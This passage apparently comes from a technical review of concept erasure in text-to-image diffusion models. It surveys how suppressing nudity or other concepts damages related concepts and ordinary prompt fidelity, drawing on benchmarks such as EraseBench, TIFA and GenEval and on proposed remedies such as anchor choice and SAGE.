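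The researchers' main method first compares the codebook vectors that the model uses for harmful and safe prompts, finds the few directions in which they differ most, and removes those directions from every entry. This step alone lowered CLIPScore on ordinary captions from 30.5 to 26.1. The method then fine-tunes the codebook on safe prompts and images, allowing changes only in directions unrelated to the harmful ones. CLIPScore recovered to 30.2, the unsafe share fell to 0.044, and FID was 70.7. Restricting the direction of the changes thus gave a safer model and better images than plain fine-tuning, so the codebook itself does not seem to be the obstacle.

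## Damage to similar and related concepts

Restricting an edit to directions linked to harmful content protects other concepts only if they don't share those directions. Harmless concepts that resemble the suppressed concept, or often appear with it, usually share some of them. A model that can no longer draw cats may therefore draw worse tigers, even if its houses look the same as before.

### Four kinds of neighbour

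The broadest test of this damage is EraseBench, a benchmark of over 100 concepts that Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google, present in *Erasing More Than Intended?*. It covers four relations between an erased concept and its neighbours:

- Visual resemblance: tigers look like cats, and wasps look like bees.
- Similar artistic style: Paul Cézanne and Émile Bernard painted somewhat like Van Gogh.
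- Membership of the same class: goldfish, guppies and clownfish are all fish.
- Habitual pairing: sun and moon, lock and key, and cup and saucer go together even though they look different.

A concept can have several kinds of neighbour. When Kim and colleagues generated lists of words to protect, the list for the tench contained other fish, such as "bass" and "pike", as well as "bait". The list for Van Gogh included "stars", "moon" and "bearded". The loss of "person" after nudity erasure is an example of damage to a concept that often appears with the erased one.

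### Why damage follows similarity

A simplified edit of one key or value matrix shows how the damage spreads. Suppose the edit must give the erased concept c the output that the original matrix W₀ gave to a replacement n, known as the anchor. If every embedding has length 1, the smallest change that does this is

W = W₀ + (W₀n − W₀c)cᵀ

The output for any other embedding p then shifts by

(W₀n − W₀c)(c · p)

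where c · p is the cosine similarity between the two concepts. If "tiger" has a similarity of 0.8 to "cat", its output moves 80% as far as the output for "cat" does. A house with a similarity of 0.1 moves a tenth as far. The bracket is the distance between the concept's old output and the anchor's, so a closer anchor reduces the damage to every neighbour.

Real erasure methods change many layers, but measurements still show more damage to concepts similar to the erased one. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the keys and values changed more for concepts whose text embeddings were closer to the erased concept's, and that the model retained those concepts less well.

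*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* tested how erasing one concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4 affects others, using 25 ImageNet classes in five groups, such as dogs, vehicles and musical instruments. After each erasure, the researchers generated 500 images of each class and ran an image classifier on them. Erasing "English springer" damaged the other dog breeds but left most other classes unaffected. Erasing one concept could also damage a second more than erasing the second damaged the first.

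Images of two classes, the oboe and the bell cote (a small shelter for church bells), got worse no matter which concept the researchers erased. The base model had drawn these classes correctly only about 60% of the time. Results were similar for Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the two classes were the projector and the bell cote. Concepts that a model has barely learned seem fragile even when they are unrelated to the erased one.

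### Recognition in EraseBench

Amara and colleagues erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five methods, using an empty prompt wherever a method needed an anchor. They wrote more than ten prompts for each concept, generated ten images per prompt and used CLIP to check whether the images showed the right thing. They report three recognition rates:

- Efficacy is the rate for the erased concept, such as "cat".
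- Generality is the rate for paraphrases of it, such as "kitten" and "tabby".
- Sensitivity is the rate for neighbours that should survive, such as "tiger".

Efficacy and generality should fall after erasure, so a low efficacy score means the erasure worked. Sensitivity should stay at the base model's level. The table gives average rates for 10 erased animals and 15 erased artists.

| Model | Erased animals (efficacy) | Paraphrases (generality) | Similar animals (sensitivity) | Erased artists (efficacy) | Similar artists (sensitivity) |
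|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 72.3% | 69.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% | 21.1% | 61.0% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% | 20.2% | 49.2% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 15.1% | 40.3% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% | 8.7% | 22.8% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% | 14.5% | 27.4% |

Artists fared worse than animals. After Receler had erased one painter, CLIP recognised similar painters only a third as often as before.

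Erasing a concept also heavily damaged others in the same class. The base model's sensitivity for these concepts was 92.1%, compared with 66.9% for MACE, 60.1% for AdvUnlearn and 36.7% for Receler. For habitual pairs, such as locks and keys, sensitivity fell from 88.5% to 86.1% with UCE and to between 57.5% and 70.7% with the other four methods. Erasing "lock" with Receler cut the recognition of keys from 98% to 30%. Keys don't look much like locks, so visual resemblance alone can't explain this drop.

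Damage varies widely between neighbouring concepts, which is not visible in the averages. Erasing "goat" with UCE cut the recognition of sheep from 99% to 37%, although the table shows almost no harm on average from UCE. With AdvUnlearn, the same erasure left sheep at 95% but cut the recognition of ibexes from 46% to 14%. After "cat" was erased, CLIP recognised 99% of the tigers generated with AdvUnlearn but only 27% of those generated with Receler. Recognition of houses and hot-air balloons stayed at 100% with every method.

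EraseBench may understate the damage because Amara and colleagues left out concepts that image generators already struggled to draw. Results for the oboe and the bell cote suggest that these concepts are the easiest to damage.

### Recognisable images with visible flaws

Because a tiger can be recognisable but badly drawn, Amara and colleagues also used a model trained on human feedback to score visible flaws, with higher scores meaning fewer flaws. Erasing "cat" lowered the score from 87.7 to 72.4 with UCE, 73.5 with MACE and 74.6 with AdvUnlearn. UCE scored lowest, although it had the best recognition rate for similar animals. When "goat", "lock" or "goldfish" was erased, UCE scored highest of the three but still 6 to 10 points below the base model.

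The flaws included misaligned body parts in animals, cropped or shrunken subjects and a lack of sharpness. Eleven people each compared 50 pairs of images of concepts that should have been preserved, with one image in each pair from the base model and the other from UCE. They preferred the base model's images for overall quality and for having fewer distortions. Their preferences were closer to neutral on which image better matched the label.

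These results make it more plausible that nudity erasure distorts human bodies, though nobody has tested this directly. The evidence comes from animals and objects, and the automatic scores are only predictions of human ratings.

### From animals and artists to harm categories

Most tests of neighbouring concepts involve animals, objects and artists, so applying their results to nudity or violence requires some inference. Only three of the 33 concepts in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) are harm categories ("nudity", "violent" and "disturbing"). In *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) checked 50 other celebrities after erasing one and 50 other styles after erasing an artist. After erasing nudity, they checked only everyday captions, because no standard set of comparable concepts exists.

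*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* erased "nudity" and "gun", which hardly affected the 25 classes it tested, except the two fragile ones. But those classes don't include people, clothing or weapons, so the test would have missed the most likely damage.

EraseBench is a partial exception, with a small set of explicit concepts, each paired with a neighbour that should survive. "Nudity" is paired with the Venus de Milo, "bikini" with gymnastic attire, "fight" with boxing, and "blood" with veins. Other pairs are harder to interpret. The neighbour of "gun" is "weapon", and a developer who suppresses guns may not want other weapons to survive. "Riot" counts as a harmless neighbour of "protest". Some of the erased concepts, such as "kimono", aren't harmful.

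Amara and colleagues summarise the explicit results with the harmonic mean of three numbers: sensitivity, 100 minus efficacy and 100 minus generality. A higher mean is better.

| Model | Visual resemblance | Same class | Habitual pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.4 | 23.5 | 19.6 |
| UCE | 63.2 | 62.6 | 76.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 67.7 | 58.3 | 71.3 |
| Receler | 68.5 | 56.3 | 74.9 |

All three methods score lowest on the group that contains nudity, guns, bikinis and fights. It is unclear from the scores whether the methods failed to erase these concepts or damaged neighbours such as the Venus de Milo. A model with an efficacy and generality of 10% that keeps 42% of the neighbours scores about 65, as does one with an efficacy and generality of 40% that keeps 80%.

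### Red cars, red buses and leaking attributes

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, found that erasing "red car" from a model damaged its images of a red bus, while erasing "car" could leave its images of a red car intact. In their sample images, models could still draw a red bird after any of the tested methods had erased "bird", but none could draw a blue chair after "blue couch" was erased.

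Similarity between prompts can explain both failures. An edit to "red car" can spread to "red bus" because their embeddings are close, and an edit to "car" can miss some red cars because the embeddings of "car" and "red car" are different enough. How much the edit changes a prompt depends on that prompt's similarity to the edited one, but the developer wants it to depend on whether the prompt contains the unwanted object.

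Saha and colleagues built their test from 79 kinds of object in COCO, excluding people. Each prompt named an object and could include one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials, or omit any of these. This gave 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. They generated four images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 before and after applying each of six methods, and report similar results for versions 1.5 and 2.1. They checked the images using CLIP and three models that answer questions about images. The table gives the CLIP results.

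| Model | Erased concept and its variants | Concepts to preserve | Attribute on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |

As in EraseBench, concepts closer to the erased one were damaged more. But the average loss across all the concepts to preserve was 25 to 39 points, and these included objects with no obvious link to the erased one. That is hard to reconcile with EraseBench, where houses and balloons were undamaged. Perhaps unusual combinations such as "a small red wooden car" are fragile in the same way as the bell cote, although the base model drew 92% of the test concepts correctly.

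The last column measures attribute leakage, in which a property of one object appears on another. Each prompt named two objects and gave an attribute to the one the method had erased, as in "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant". With "couch" erased, the plant could turn blue. The base model made this mistake 35% of the time, and erasure raised that rate by 17 to 26 percentage points.

Saha and colleagues traced one example in the model's attention maps, which show which parts of the image each word affects. Before "bench" was erased, the word "wooden" acted mainly on the bench. With the bench gone, it acted on the bird beside it, and the model drew a wooden bird. Because the dataset excludes people, it is unknown whether a word like "naked" could move from a suppressed subject to another figure in the same way.

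Broad category names were poor targets for erasure. After "vehicle" was erased, prompts for particular vehicles still produced a vehicle in 92% to 95% of cases, compared with 96% for the base model. Erasing an object's variants one after another removed the object more reliably than erasing them all at once. That comparison covers only the erased object, so it is unknown how much damage so many edits do to related concepts.

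### Sparing neighbours or erasing more

UCE preserved neighbouring concepts best in both benchmarks, but in EraseBench it also removed the least of the target concepts. CLIP still recognised 41.8% of the animals that UCE was meant to erase and 68.3% of their paraphrases. Receler removed far more of both but did more damage to neighbouring concepts. A method that changes the model less tends to preserve more of everything, including the unwanted concept.

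However, methods that erase more do not always preserve less. In the test by Saha and colleagues, SPM erased the least and preserved the least, while RECE erased the most and preserved more than any method except UCE.

UCE can also damage concepts it is meant to preserve. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* reports an experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in which each method erased five ImageNet classes at once and tried to preserve five others. UCE erased its target classes completely, but a classifier's top prediction was correct for only 23.4% of the images of the other five, compared with 78.0% for the base model and between 41.2% and 55.2% for the other existing methods. Amara and colleagues mostly erased one concept at a time, which may be why UCE performed so much better in their test.

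*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) argues that the overlap between a concept and its neighbours limits what any method can achieve, including methods that make the edit during sampling. These range from methods that erase the concept strongly but heavily damage its neighbours to methods that preserve the neighbours well but leave traces of the concept.

Chatthee and colleagues found the same tension on FLUX when they erased Barack Obama, Van Gogh and Mickey Mouse in separate tests. ESD removed all three but badly changed Donald Duck, while UCE left the erased concept recognisable in a third of the images. The result is preliminary because they tested only three concepts, none of which was a harm category.

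### Choosing an anchor

Damage grows with the distance between a concept and its anchor, so the choice of anchor should matter. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* confirms this with a comparison of seven anchors for erasing the same concepts. A synonym did the least damage but left much of the concept in place. An empty prompt did more damage, about as much as unrelated concepts did. Close relatives that were not synonyms worked best, such as "clumber spaniel" for "English springer" or "moving van" for "garbage truck".

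AGE, which searches for such anchors, preserved other classes much better than UCE in the experiment with five erased classes. The classifier recognised 73.6% of the images of the preserved classes, close to the base model's 78.0%. It failed to recognise 98.1% of the images of the erased classes, so the better preservation weakened erasure only slightly.

In a visual example from *UnHype* (2026), erasing "chain saw" with an empty anchor made hand saws and power drills lose their characteristic appearance, but they remained intact when the anchor was a broader category. Amara and colleagues used empty anchors in their main tests, so part of the damage they found was probably avoidable.

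They also tried replacing Van Gogh with "Post-Impressionism" and Grumpy Cat with "Internet meme", and the model still drew neighbouring concepts poorly. Both anchors are broad categories, and the seven-anchor comparison suggests that more closely related concepts would have worked better. Even so, the result shows that choosing an anchor that sounds sensible does not always prevent this damage.

Chatthee and colleagues limit how far the edit moves the concept. Their training pushes the new output for c away from its old output only until the two are sufficiently different. It also requires

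cos(Wc, W₀n) / cos(W₀c, W₀n) ≥ 0.4

so the edited concept must keep at least 40% of its original similarity to the anchor. If "nurse" starts with a similarity of 0.9 to "professional", it must keep 0.36. A street performer who starts at 0.4 need keep only 0.16. A single fixed threshold would be too strict for one or too loose for the other.

When used to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one method kept images for everyday captions much closer to the base model's than earlier methods did. On a distance measure similar to FID, it scored 1.4, compared with 4.1 for UCE, 13.9 for ESD and 139.5 for STEREO. This shows less general damage, but everyday captions rarely involve the concepts closest to nudity, such as swimwear or classical statues.

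Another approach varies the words around the concept being erased. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that erasing "man" degrades images of "woman" because both involve faces and bodies. Their method maps a person's name plus "waving" to "a man waving", and does the same for many other contexts, rather than mapping only the name to "a man". They argue that these longer prompts overlap less with neighbouring concepts than a keyword alone does.

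Choosing an anchor is harder for harm categories. The concepts closest to a violent scene may also be violent, which limits how near the anchor can be. Even a carefully chosen anchor does not always prevent such damage. After AGE erased nudity, the model left people out of some harmless portraits.

### Protecting neighbours by name

A developer can also add neighbouring concepts to the retain term. When erasing "cat", Amara and colleagues added similar animals, such as tigers and panthers, one by one. Images of these animals improved but remained worse than before the erasure. Adding unrelated things such as houses and boats did not prevent the flaws. As the researchers added more similar animals, the model began to generate cats again.

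A likely reason is that if a least-squares edit must keep the matrix's old output for several animals whose embeddings resemble that of "cat", it can't easily change the output for "cat". Preserving more neighbours leaves fewer directions in which to make the change.

Amara and colleagues had more success by erasing a concept together with its paraphrases, which made the erasure more complete. This improved the score for visible flaws to 78.3, from 71.9 when they erased the concept alone. Adding unrelated concepts to the erasure gave 71.4.

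A more precise option is to use the neighbours to decide which part of the concept to remove. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, change the value vectors during sampling and leave the weights alone. An earlier method, AdaVD, subtracts whatever part of a value vector v points along the erased concept's vector t. Upman and colleagues instead subtract the part along

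d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

The rows of B are the value vectors of the M concepts to keep, I is the identity matrix, and γ sets the weight given to those concepts. The inverse shrinks the parts of t that those concepts share.

Suppose a vector has two coordinates, one for a general cartoon look and one for Snoopy's particular features. Let Snoopy be (1, 1) and Mickey Mouse be (1, 0). AdaVD at full strength turns Snoopy into (0, 0), but it also turns Mickey into (0.5, −0.5), which removes half of his cartoon look. Now suppose that BᵀB/M is 2 for the cartoon look and 0 for Snoopy's features, with γ = 0.5. Then d = (1/2.5, 1/0.5) = (0.4, 2). Removing each vector's component along d turns Snoopy into about (0.77, −0.15), a cartoon without Snoopy's features, and Mickey into about (0.96, −0.19).

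On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this method reduced the damage in every comparison after erasing Snoopy. FID for images of Mickey fell from 5.7 with AdaVD to 4.4, and for SpongeBob from 8.6 to 7.4. The images also matched "Snoopy" less well than with AdaVD, so the improvement didn't come from weaker erasure. But when Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy and Mickey together, Mickey was erased less thoroughly than with AdaVD. They tested characters, styles and celebrities. Applying the method to nudity would require a good list of harmless neighbouring concepts.

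*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that methods that restrict the edit to one region of an image determine where to erase but not which similar concepts to keep. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) notes that erasure guided by example images may also suppress unrelated things with a similar shape or pose.

### Moving harmless concepts towards unsafe ones

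Damage to neighbouring concepts might also make a model less safe. In *DTVI*, Tan, Wang and Wang (2026) tested suppression methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that some produced more unsafe images than the unmodified model. On I2P's sexual prompts, the increase was 12% for ESD and 38% for SafeGen, which edits layers that don't process text. Tan and colleagues inspected images behind such increases by hand and judged 45 of 68 unsafe for ESD, 12 of 20 for UCE and 20 of 36 for SafeGen. Their explanation is that suppressing one concept can push adjacent, harmless concepts towards unsafe regions of the model's concept space. They did not measure this movement, and the test prompts were already unsafe, so the results don't establish that harmless prompts began producing unsafe images. The increase for ESD also conflicts with the large reduction in nudity that Kim and colleagues measured on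 Stable Diffusion 1.4. Tan and colleagues had ESD erase seven broad categories at once, which may have weakened its effect on each.

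## Wrong counts, colours and objects in ordinary prompts

Some collateral loss has no obvious connection with the suppressed concept. Once trained to avoid nudity, Stable Diffusion 1.4 may draw the wrong number of vases, give them the wrong colour or leave the yellow off a bird's beak. The pictures can still look good, so someone has to compare each one with its prompt to find the mistakes.

Research papers seldom make that comparison. Yousaf and colleagues list how the papers on twelve safety methods tested ordinary images, and every paper used FID, CLIPScore or both.

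### Why FID and CLIPScore can stay level

FID only compares one set of images with another, so it doesn't use the prompts. Suppose a model draws 10,000 good images and someone shuffles them among the prompts, so that the prompt for three dogs now comes with a picture of a teapot. Nearly every image is wrong for its prompt, but FID stays the same because the set of images hasn't changed.

Real models make smaller mistakes, which FID doesn't detect for the same reason. FID can even improve as these mistakes become more common, if the changed model's images look more like the reference photographs but follow their prompts less closely.

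CLIPScore does use the prompt, but it measures only overall similarity. A picture of two dogs on a lawn closely matches the prompt "three dogs on a lawn", and CLIP is bad at counting. Yousaf and colleagues show cases where an image with the wrong vases or the wrong beak gets a higher CLIPScore than the correct one. They also tested ten versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on T2I-CompBench++, which uses detailed prompts. CLIPScore ranged only from 0.28 to 0.31, while the score for correct colours ranged from 0.18 to 0.39.

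### Checking an image piece by piece

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, proposed turning each prompt into questions about the image. For the prompt "A photo of three dogs", a language model picks out the elements "photo", "three" and "dogs" and writes two questions for each. For "three", it writes "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", with a choice of answers. Another model answers the questions from the prompt's text alone, and the method discards any question on which the two models disagree. People who checked 1,000 of the remaining questions found 7 unreasonable.

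Finally, a model that can answer questions about pictures looks at the generated image. The score is

TIFA = (questions answered correctly) / (all questions)

If the image shows two dogs and all six questions were kept, the four about the photo and the dogs count as correct and the two about the number count as wrong, for a score of 0.67. The public test has 4,081 prompts, about half of them COCO captions, and 25,829 questions in 12 categories. Hu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.60 between TIFA and human judgements of how well images match their prompts, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore.

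*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses an object detector instead of questions. Its 553 prompts follow simple patterns, such as "a photo of a yellow carrot" or "a photo of three giraffes". The detector finds and counts the objects. To check a colour, the program crops the image to the object, replaces the background with grey and uses CLIP to classify the object's colour. An image passes only if it matches everything in the prompt, so the two dogs would score zero.

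GenEval agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, close to the 88% on which the annotators agreed with each other. CLIPScore reached 80% when Ghosh and colleagues chose the best pass mark for each task. It did slightly better than GenEval on single objects and colours but 22 points worse on counting, so it is a reasonable test of whether an object is present but a poor test of how many there are.

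### Stable Diffusion 1.4 under TIFA

In July 2026, Yousaf and colleagues used both tests to re-evaluate eight published safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated one image for each TIFA prompt, with the same random seed for every method, and used the vision-language model Qwen-3-32B to answer the questions. The table shows results for seven of the methods, with TIFA scores given as percentages of correct answers.

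| Model | TIFA, all | Food | Counting | Colour | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 76.3 | 84.1 | 63.6 | 79.9 | 17.23 | 26.5 |
| RECE | 74.8 | 80.2 | 61.1 | 79.9 | 17.51 | 26.0 |
| SLD | 73.9 | 82.3 | 63.0 | 77.8 | 21.85 | 25.5 |
| DES | 71.6 | 71.1 | 59.3 | 73.7 | 16.23 | 25.5 |
| STEREO | 69.9 | 79.4 | 61.9 | 73.7 | 21.69 | 24.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 68.7 | 44.5 | 64.6 | 20.67 | 23.9 |
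| MACE | 62.6 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 62.5 | 24.87 | 23.8 |
| Safe-CLIP | 60.1 | 58.1 | 56.6 | 69.5 | 33.40 | 22.3 |

DES is the clearest case of a misleading FID. Its FID improved from 17.23 to 16.23, but its TIFA score fell by 4.7 points overall and by 13 points on food. DES got about 118 more of the 911 food questions wrong than the base model did. Food makes up less than 4% of all the questions, so this loss has little effect on the overall score.

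Yousaf and colleagues say that FID and CLIPScore create an illusion that the models have kept their quality. Their table supports this better for FID than for CLIPScore. CLIPScore ranks the models in the same order as TIFA, apart from a tie between SLD and DES, so it did reflect the loss of quality. But AdvUnlearn's drop in CLIPScore from 26.5 to 23.9 looks minor, while its accuracy on counting questions fell by 19 points. CLIPScore also didn't show where the damage was. For DES, it stayed near 0.30 in every category, including food. FID ranks the models in the wrong order, placing AdvUnlearn above SLD even though SLD's TIFA score is almost 11 points higher.

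TIFA also misses some quality loss. AdvUnlearn and MACE have nearly the same TIFA score, although MACE kept people in 95% of harmless portraits on the CARE score and AdvUnlearn in only 36%. Some TIFA categories have too few questions to be reliable. RECE seems to improve on the base model by almost 9 points on shape, but that category has only 69 questions, so the gain amounts to six questions.

AlignGuard, a preference method, changed FID and CLIPScore little on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but on Stable Diffusion 2.1 it lowered accuracy, as measured by TIFA, from 79.1 to 75.9. The largest fall, 5.4 points, was on questions about what people and animals are doing. The overall loss is small compared with those of AdvUnlearn and MACE, but AlignGuard also blocked far fewer adversarial prompts than the strongest methods.

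### Larger falls on GenEval

Yousaf and colleagues used four of GenEval's six tasks. They left out relative position and prompts with two objects in two colours because the base model almost always fails those. The table shows the percentage of images that passed.

| Model | One object | Colour | Count | Two objects | Average | Fall from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 98.1 | 73.4 | 36.9 | 34.9 | 60.8 | – |
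| SLD | 97.5 | 70.2 | 40.0 | 25.8 | 58.4 | 3.9% |
| DES | 96.6 | 68.9 | 31.3 | 30.1 | 56.7 | 6.8% |
| RECE | 96.6 | 70.0 | 30.9 | 27.5 | 56.2 | 7.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 96.3 | 72.9 | 27.2 | 20.5 | 54.2 | 10.9% |
| STEREO | 88.4 | 60.4 | 20.9 | 17.2 | 46.7 | 23.2% |
| Safe-CLIP | 76.4 | 49.7 | 21.2 | 9.2 | 39.1 | 35.7% |
| MACE | 80.6 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 8.8 | 36.2 | 40.5% |

MACE lost 40.5% of its GenEval score but only 18% of its TIFA score. Part of the difference probably comes from the scoring, since TIFA gives credit for each correct detail, while GenEval requires the whole image to be correct. Scores fell most on prompts with two objects. MACE drew both objects in 8.8% of cases, a quarter of the base model's rate, though it still drew a single object in 80.6%.

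AdvUnlearn's colour score was almost the same as the base model's on GenEval but 15 points lower on TIFA. GenEval's colour prompts name a single object, whereas TIFA's prompts usually describe a scene with several elements. AdvUnlearn may be able to draw a yellow carrot but get colours wrong when there is more to draw, which would fit its poor results with two objects. STEREO scored better than AdvUnlearn on TIFA but much worse on GenEval, so a developer who ran only one of these tests could easily pick the wrong method.

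Long prompts may be harder still. Yousaf and colleagues took 100 harmless prompts from DPG-Bench, averaging 66 words, and had GPT-4o judge the images. The base model scored 56.1, STEREO 44.7, DES 44.5 and AdvUnlearn 34.0. DES lost about 21% of its score, compared with 6% on TIFA. The two tests are scored differently, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but people who write long prompts probably notice more of the damage.

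### How crowded embeddings could cause the mistakes

DES, AdvUnlearn and Safe-CLIP train the text encoder and leave the denoising network unchanged. The network gets all its information about the prompt from the encoder's embeddings. If training makes the embeddings of "two dogs" and "three dogs" nearly identical, the network can't reliably draw the right number.

Yousaf and colleagues propose that this is what happens, and call it semantic collapse. Training for safety pulls many unsafe prompts towards a few safe targets, and harmless prompts move too. They measure the result in two ways. Let z₁ to z_B be the embeddings of B harmless prompts, each scaled to length 1, and let m be their average. The spread is

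S = (1/B) Σ ‖zᵢ − m‖²

and the spread ratio is S after training divided by S before. A ratio below 1 means that the embeddings have moved closer together.

The other measure tracks which prompts are neighbours. For each prompt, take its K nearest neighbours before training, N₀, and after training, N₁. The overlap is

J = |N₀ ∩ N₁| / |N₀ ∪ N₁|

which is the number of prompts on both lists divided by the number on either. It is 1 if the neighbours are the same and 0 if they are all different.

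Three invented prompts, with two coordinates each, are enough to show both effects:

| Prompt | Before | After | Nearest neighbour before | Nearest neighbour after | J (K = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "three dogs" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | "two dogs" | "a cat" | 0 |
| "two dogs" | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | "three dogs" | "a cat" | 0 |
| "a cat" | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | "two dogs" | "two dogs" | 1 |

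Before training, the average is (0.6, 0.53). The squared distances from it are 0.44, 0.04 and 0.58, so the spread is 0.36. After training, the average is (0.8, 0.47), the squared distances are 0.26, 0.15 and 0.02, and the spread is 0.14. The spread ratio is therefore 0.4. The average overlap is one third.

The example also shows why Yousaf and colleagues object to retain terms that treat each prompt separately. The old and new embeddings of "two dogs" have a similarity of 0.96, so the retain term would barely penalise the change, even though the prompt's nearest neighbour is now a cat.

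Real encoders changed less than this. DES had a spread ratio of 0.80 and an average overlap of 0.52, and AdvUnlearn had 0.71 and 0.50. With five neighbours per prompt, an overlap of about 0.5 means a typical prompt kept three or four.

### What the correlations leave unproved

Within DES, the images got worse in the categories whose embeddings changed most. Food had the lowest spread ratio, 0.68, and the largest TIFA loss. Across the categories, the TIFA loss tended to be larger where the spread ratio was lower (correlation −0.86) and where the neighbour overlap was lower (correlation −0.90).

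These correlations are strong, but they come from only 11 categories in one trained model, and two of the categories are small. They also don't show that crowded embeddings or changed neighbours make images worse. If training disturbed food prompts more than others, it would crowd their embeddings together, change their neighbours and worsen their images, but it might worsen the images through some other mechanism. It is also unclear why training against nudity should affect food more than people and animals, which lost only 4 points.

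Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) point to one such alternative in *CE-SDWV*. They found that nudity, like the puppy in the *MACE* experiment, can survive in Stable Diffusion 1.4 after the token for "naked" is removed, because other tokens carry traces of it. A thorough method therefore has to alter many tokens, and the denoising network then draws unrelated details badly because the altered embeddings differ from those it was trained on. On this account, crowding may be only a sign of how far the embeddings have moved.

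AdvUnlearn and DES have almost the same neighbour overlap, yet their TIFA scores differ by 8.5 points, so lost neighbours can't explain the gap. Crowding might explain it, because the two methods differ more in spread ratio than in neighbour overlap.

Crowding in the text encoder can't be the only cause of such mistakes, whatever its role in DES. MACE, RECE and STEREO don't change the text encoder or its embeddings, yet MACE still had one of the lowest TIFA scores and the lowest GenEval score. Yousaf and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation and remedy apply only to methods that change the text embeddings. Taking the same two measurements on the keys and values, which MACE does change, could show whether crowding occurs there instead.

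### SAGE

A better test of a proposed cause is to remove it and see whether the damage goes away. Yousaf and colleagues did roughly this with SAGE (Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization), which adds two losses to the training objective of DES. One of them guards the spread:

max(0, S_base − S_new)

In the dog example, this loss would be about 0.21. It is zero whenever the new spread is at least as large as the old one, so it penalises embeddings for crowding together but not for moving apart. A version that penalised both gave a lower CLIPScore, 25.9 instead of 26.4.

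The other loss guards the neighbours. For each prompt, the program finds the 15 most similar prompts under the base encoder and records how similar each pair is before and after training. It rescales both sets of similarities to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and computes

1 − average of (old similarity × new similarity)

This is one minus the correlation between the old and new similarities, so it preserves the pattern of similarities but not their overall level. If the similarities of three pairs went from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, the loss would be zero even though the prompts had become much harder to tell apart. The spread loss covers this case.

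The base encoder's neighbourhoods also link harmless prompts to nudity, and restoring those links could undo some of the suppression. The program therefore adds the base encoder's embedding of "nudity" to every prompt's new embedding before measuring the new similarities. Without this step, more adversarial prompts succeeded.

The table shows what each loss contributes on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Training objective | TIFA | FID | CLIPScore |
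|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 71.6 | 16.23 | 25.5 |
| DES + spread loss | 74.5 | 15.74 | 26.2 |
| DES + neighbour loss | 76.0 | 15.99 | 26.2 |
| SAGE (both) | 75.4 | 15.93 | 26.4 |

SAGE recovered most of what DES had lost, scoring 75.4 to the base model's 76.3. Its food score was 83.5, almost back to 84.1. It lost only 1.6% on GenEval and scored 53.0 on the long prompts, well above DES. Adversarial prompts succeeded about as rarely against SAGE as against DES.

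The neighbour loss alone gave a slightly higher TIFA score than both losses together, so the pattern of similarities seems to matter more than the overall spread. The comparison between DES and AdvUnlearn suggested the opposite. The table isn't conclusive, because the neighbour loss may also have restored some of the spread.

These results support the proposed cause better than the correlations do, but they also fit Tu and colleagues' explanation. Both losses keep the new encoder closer to the old one, so the denoising network receives more familiar embeddings. A useful control would be DES with more weight on its ordinary retain term, tuned to suppress nudity equally well. If that also restored the TIFA score, the particular geometry would matter less than the amount of change. The published ablations don't include this comparison.

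SAGE also worked less well outside its main test. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, TIFA fell from 79.1 to 75.7, and the food score fell by 6.5 points. When Yousaf and colleagues extended the training from nudity to violence and illegal activity on Stable Diffusion 1.5, CLIPScore was 24.9, against 26.3 for nudity alone and 26.5 for the base model. They give no TIFA score for the broader version, but CLIPScore followed TIFA fairly closely in the main comparison, so a fall of 1.6 points from the base model suggests a noticeable loss.

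### Text and attention in newer models

The size and cause of these losses may not carry over to newer generators, which handle the prompt differently. In Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder, each token uses information only from the tokens before it, and information builds up towards the end of the prompt. FLUX uses T5, an encoder that lets each token use information from all the others.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uni-AdaVD*, tested concept erasure by setting some of the text's value vectors to zero. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, zeroing the vectors for the prompt's words removed Snoopy, while zeroing those for the end markers worked better for nudity. In FLUX, neither reliably removed the concept, because T5 had spread it across the whole prompt.

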